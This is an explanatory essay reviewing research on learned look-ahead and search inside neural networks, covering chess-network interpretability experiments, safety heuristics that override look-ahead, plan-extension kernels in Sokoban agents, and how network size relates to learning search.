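Language models regain a loop when they write out their intermediate steps, a technique called chain of thought. For each new token, the model runs all its layers again with the same weights and reads what it has written so far. A model with 50 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can perform up to 50,000 layers of computation in sequence. The last layers can pass their results to the first layers of the next pass only through the written token, so a long search of this kind has to write intermediate results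 as text.

A model that can write out the steps of a search has less need to fit the whole search into one forward pass. Hubinger and colleagues expected search that programmers build into a system, such as the tree search in chess engines, to have the same effect. The more optimization the surrounding program does, the less the network gains by learning to do it internally.

### Width and depth

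Extra parameters can add neurons to each layer of a network or add more layers. Wider layers have room for more heuristics, which can all run at the same time. Adding layers allows more steps in sequence, which search needs whenever one step depends on the result of the step before. A path-finder that extends its route by one square per layer needs 50 layers for a route of 50 squares, or 25 if it works from both ends at once, no matter how many neurons each layer has.

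A different procedure can use fewer layers if the network is wider. Suppose the network first records which pairs of squares are one step apart, then which are within two steps, then four, and so on. Six doublings cover routes of up to 64 steps. A 10 by 10 board has 10,000 pairs of squares, and each doubling checks 100 possible midpoints per pair, or a million combinations. The wide network finishes in a few layers, but it also works out routes between squares that are irrelevant to the problem.

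Width can therefore support search, though usually less efficiently than depth. It supports heuristics more directly, which fits Wurgaft and colleagues' finding that wider transformers memorize more. Two networks with the same number of parameters may differ greatly in how easily they can learn to search, a difference that a measure of overparameterization based on storage alone does not capture.

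### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a tree search written by programmers. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the engine's policy network on its own. This network takes a position and gives a probability for each legal move. It is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters that treats each of the 64 squares as a token. Even without tree search, it reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

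This is a favourable case for learned search, because the network was trained to predict the results of tree searches guided by an earlier model. Jenner and colleagues looked for positions where the network was especially likely to look ahead. They started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept the about 22,500 that the full network solved but a smaller, weaker version could not. They then ran three tests, all concerning the move the player would make after the opponent's reply.

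The first test replaced the values stored for one square with values from a slightly altered position and measured how much this damaged the network's answer. Replacing the values at the square where the player's later move would land had an unusually large effect. In layer 10, it reduced the odds of the correct move enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. On a logarithmic scale, the largest effect among the unrelated squares was less than a third as big.

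For the second test, Jenner and colleagues studied attention heads, including one in layer 12 that often copies information from the landing square of the later move to that of the first. They set the single number that controls this connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network. In more than 10% of the puzzles, this was enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18% or less. They also found 78 heads whose attention follows the moves of knights, bishops or rooks. Blocking the relevant ones from carrying information out of the later landing square had a similarly large effect in 60% of the puzzles.

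Finally, they trained a probe, a small model that reads information from a network's internal values, to predict the player's later move. It was right 92% of the time. The same kind of probe was right only 15% of the time on a copy of the network with random weights, so the probe was not working out the moves by itself.

These tests show that the network represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether it compares several lines of play, so the results do not establish that it searches. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and reported evidence that it considers several possible sequences. The behaviour varied strongly from one position to another. Considering several sequences is closer to learned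 search, though a network could represent two lines of play without scoring both by the same criterion.

### Heuristics that override look-ahead

Look-ahead does not always determine the network's answer. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) fed the values from each layer of the same network directly into the part that outputs moves, to see which move the network would have chosen had it stopped there. In some puzzles, the correct move appeared in the middle layers but was not the final answer. Using Jenner and colleagues' selection rules, they found 8,648 such "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved.

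Sandmann and colleagues repeated the three tests for look-ahead on the forgotten puzzles and obtained similar patterns, with somewhat smaller effects from the interventions. The look-ahead was still working, but late layers increasingly favoured safe moves over aggressive ones. In this set, 87% of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the network replaced the correct move with a quiet one in 68% of the puzzles. When the researchers adjusted the internal values to counteract this preference, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

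The preference for safety is presumably a good heuristic in most games, which would explain why the network learned it. But it is wrong in these positions, and the network contained enough information to tell. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, the part that predicts the outcome of the game rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the chosen move. The tree search that the network learned to imitate would have put almost all its weight on the solution, so the network was not only reproducing mistakes in its training target.

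This network contains both search and heuristics, whereas the compression argument assumes that one replaces the other. Similarly, the image classifiers trained on partly random labels contained both a general rule and a list of memorized exceptions. A compact procedure can save the network from storing many heuristics, but those that remain can still help determine its output.

Sandmann and colleagues held a tournament between versions of the network that stopped after different layers. Ratings rose from 351 with no layers to 1,082 after eleven, and the last four layers added another 1,186 points. The sharp improvement begins at about the depth where Jenner and colleagues saw information about later moves reach the square of the first move. This would make sense if the early layers prepare a look-ahead whose result arrives late. However, stopping the network early can only reveal what its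 output stage can read, so the method may underestimate what the middle layers have computed.

Chess networks may contain many shallow heuristics alongside their look-ahead. Jenner and colleagues cite earlier evidence that residual networks, in which each layer adds its output to a running total, tend to combine the outputs of many shallow circuits. They selected positions that were difficult to judge without looking ahead, so their results do not measure how often the network relies on look-ahead in ordinary play.

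### Planning in Sokoban agents

The most detailed evidence of learned search comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push can make a level impossible to solve. In 2019, Guez and colleagues introduced a recurrent network that learned to play the game well through reinforcement learning, without a built-in planning algorithm. The network runs its three convolutional layers three times before each move. It carries its internal state from one move to the next.

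Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a version with 1.29 million parameters. Probes on its internal state predicted the direction in which each box would later move, up to 50 steps in advance, with over 90% accuracy. To check that the network used this information, they changed the internal state so that the probe would predict a different direction. The network changed its action accordingly in 49% of cases, and in 83% when they counted a case as successful if the change worked for any direction that would not obviously ruin the level. Bush and colleagues (2025) independently found a similar plan in the same kind of network and altered it in 200 small, hand-designed levels.

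Giving the network six extra rounds of computation before its first move improved its plans, increasing its success rate by 4.7%. The network also gained extra computation time by walking in circles, usually within the first five moves of a level, although every step carries a small penalty. The six extra rounds eliminated about 75% of these early circles. A fixed set of heuristics that mapped each position to a move would not benefit from the extra time.

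In 2024, however, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded with low confidence that the network did not search. They defined search as generating several plans, evaluating them and selecting the best, and they could not find a stored value for each plan. The time the network needed for a level also did not correlate with the amount of work done by A*, a standard search algorithm.

Their later study of the weights supports the opposite conclusion. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined the network's 96 channels, each of which stores one number per square of the board. In 59 of them, the path channels, a high number at a square generally means that a box or the player will later leave that square in a particular direction. Erasing the memory of the path channels between moves reduced the network's success rate by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37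 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while erasing a random 37 of the path channels reduced it by 41.3%.

The procedure that builds the plans has several parts:

- The first layers mark a few squares next to the boxes, the player and the targets as possible beginnings and ends of paths.
- Small sets of weights, called plan extension kernels, lengthen each path by a square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. They prefer straight lines and turn mainly when the way ahead is blocked.
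- Walls and other obstacles add negative numbers. The same kernels carry these back along the path and erase it, which lets another route take over.
- Where two routes for a box conflict, the one with the higher numbers suppresses the other.

To test the last part, the researchers built a level with two equally good routes. Both were active at first, and within two moves the slightly stronger one had eliminated the other. When they removed the weights that connect the two directions, both routes stayed active. They found the extension kernels and the same selection mechanism in four other networks trained from different random starting weights.

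This procedure is learned search in the sense that it generates alternative routes, discards some and chooses between the rest by a criterion. Taufeeque and colleagues also call the network a mesa-optimizer, a term that requires an explicit internal objective. They argue that the numbers in the path channels resemble a value function, an estimate of how much reward each action will bring. The resemblance is incomplete because the path channels leave out the 0.1 penalty that the training reward subtracts for every step. The network usually takes the shorter route only because the kernels, working a few squares at a time, finish it sooner. Much of what the network optimizes is therefore a side effect of how the procedure runs, and it is debatable whether this counts as an explicit objective.

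Weight-sharing lets this design use far fewer weights. A plan extension kernel that connects one channel to another has nine weights, and the network applies it to 100 squares in each of the three rounds before a move. Without sharing, the same work would take 2,700 weights, and 900 more for each additional round. Sokoban also fits one of Vendrov's exceptions, since its levels are randomly generated and a wrong move is often irreversible.

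The learned procedure extends only partly to levels larger than the 10-by-10 boards used in training. After Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the output stage, which accepts only boards of that size, the network solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger in both dimensions, compared with 221 of 486 within the original limits. In long zigzag corridors, it solved every board up to 15 by 15 and failed on larger ones however much extra time it had. When they multiplied the extension kernels by 1.4 in the later study, longer plans remained stable and the network solved a 40-by-40 level. Training had thus produced a general procedure with kernel strengths set for the training boards. By contrast, Knutson and colleagues studied recurrent networks trained on mazes in 2024 and argued that they fail to learn a correct general algorithm.

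### Network size in these experiments

These findings show that training can produce look-ahead and something close to search. They provide little evidence about what spare parameters do, because none of the studies varied network size while keeping architecture and data the same. Jenner and colleagues used a smaller chess network, but only to select positions. Sandmann and colleagues compared layers within one trained network. The five Sokoban networks with the same planning mechanism were all the same size.

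The closest comparison is between the recurrent Sokoban network and a residual network without recurrence, which Taufeeque and colleagues also trained in 2024. The residual network has 3.07 million parameters, 2.4 times as many as the recurrent one, but it cannot reuse its layers. The table gives the share of medium-difficulty levels each network solved at different points in training.

| Training steps | Recurrent network, 1.29 million parameters | Residual network, 3.07 million parameters |
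|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 47.9% | 18.6% |
| 500 million | 66.6% | 39.7% |
| 1 billion | 70.4% | 50.0% |
| 2 billion | 76.6% | 59.4% |

The recurrent network did better throughout, although its lead shrank from 29 percentage points to 17. Reusing weights seems to have mattered more than having more of them, at least for this length of training, but the two networks differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of size. The larger network also formed plans, which a probe could read with an F1 score of 84.5%, close to the recurrent network's 86.4%. But it recomputed its plan from scratch at every move, and the plans did not improve as the game went on. We can't tell from the probe whether the larger network found its plans by search or by heuristics.

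Both networks were probably too small to store the solutions to their training levels. Half of the 900,000 levels can be solved in 30 steps or fewer. With four possible moves at each step, a 30-step solution takes up to 60 bits to record, which comes to about 54 million bits for all the levels. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the recurrent network could store 4.6 million bits and the residual network 11 million. This comparison is rough, because the capacity figure comes from language models and the solutions contain patterns that would let them be compressed. It still suggests that both networks were well short of being overparameterized by the data yardstick. Finding search in the recurrent network is therefore what the capacity argument predicts, but it doesn't test the case of abundant parameters.

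The same is probably true of the chess network. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store about 390 million bits, or 39,000 heuristics of 10,000 bits each. Engine self-play can generate an almost unlimited number of new positions, so the network's training data could easily exceed what it can memorize.

Researchers could test this directly by training the recurrent Sokoban network at several widths on a fixed set of levels, with the set small enough for the widest version to store every solution. They could then look for the plan extension kernels in each version. If the kernels disappeared as the network widened, spare capacity would have removed the reason to learn them. If they remained, some other compression pressure, or how quickly a recurrent network learns a shared step, would have been enough to produce search without limited capacity.
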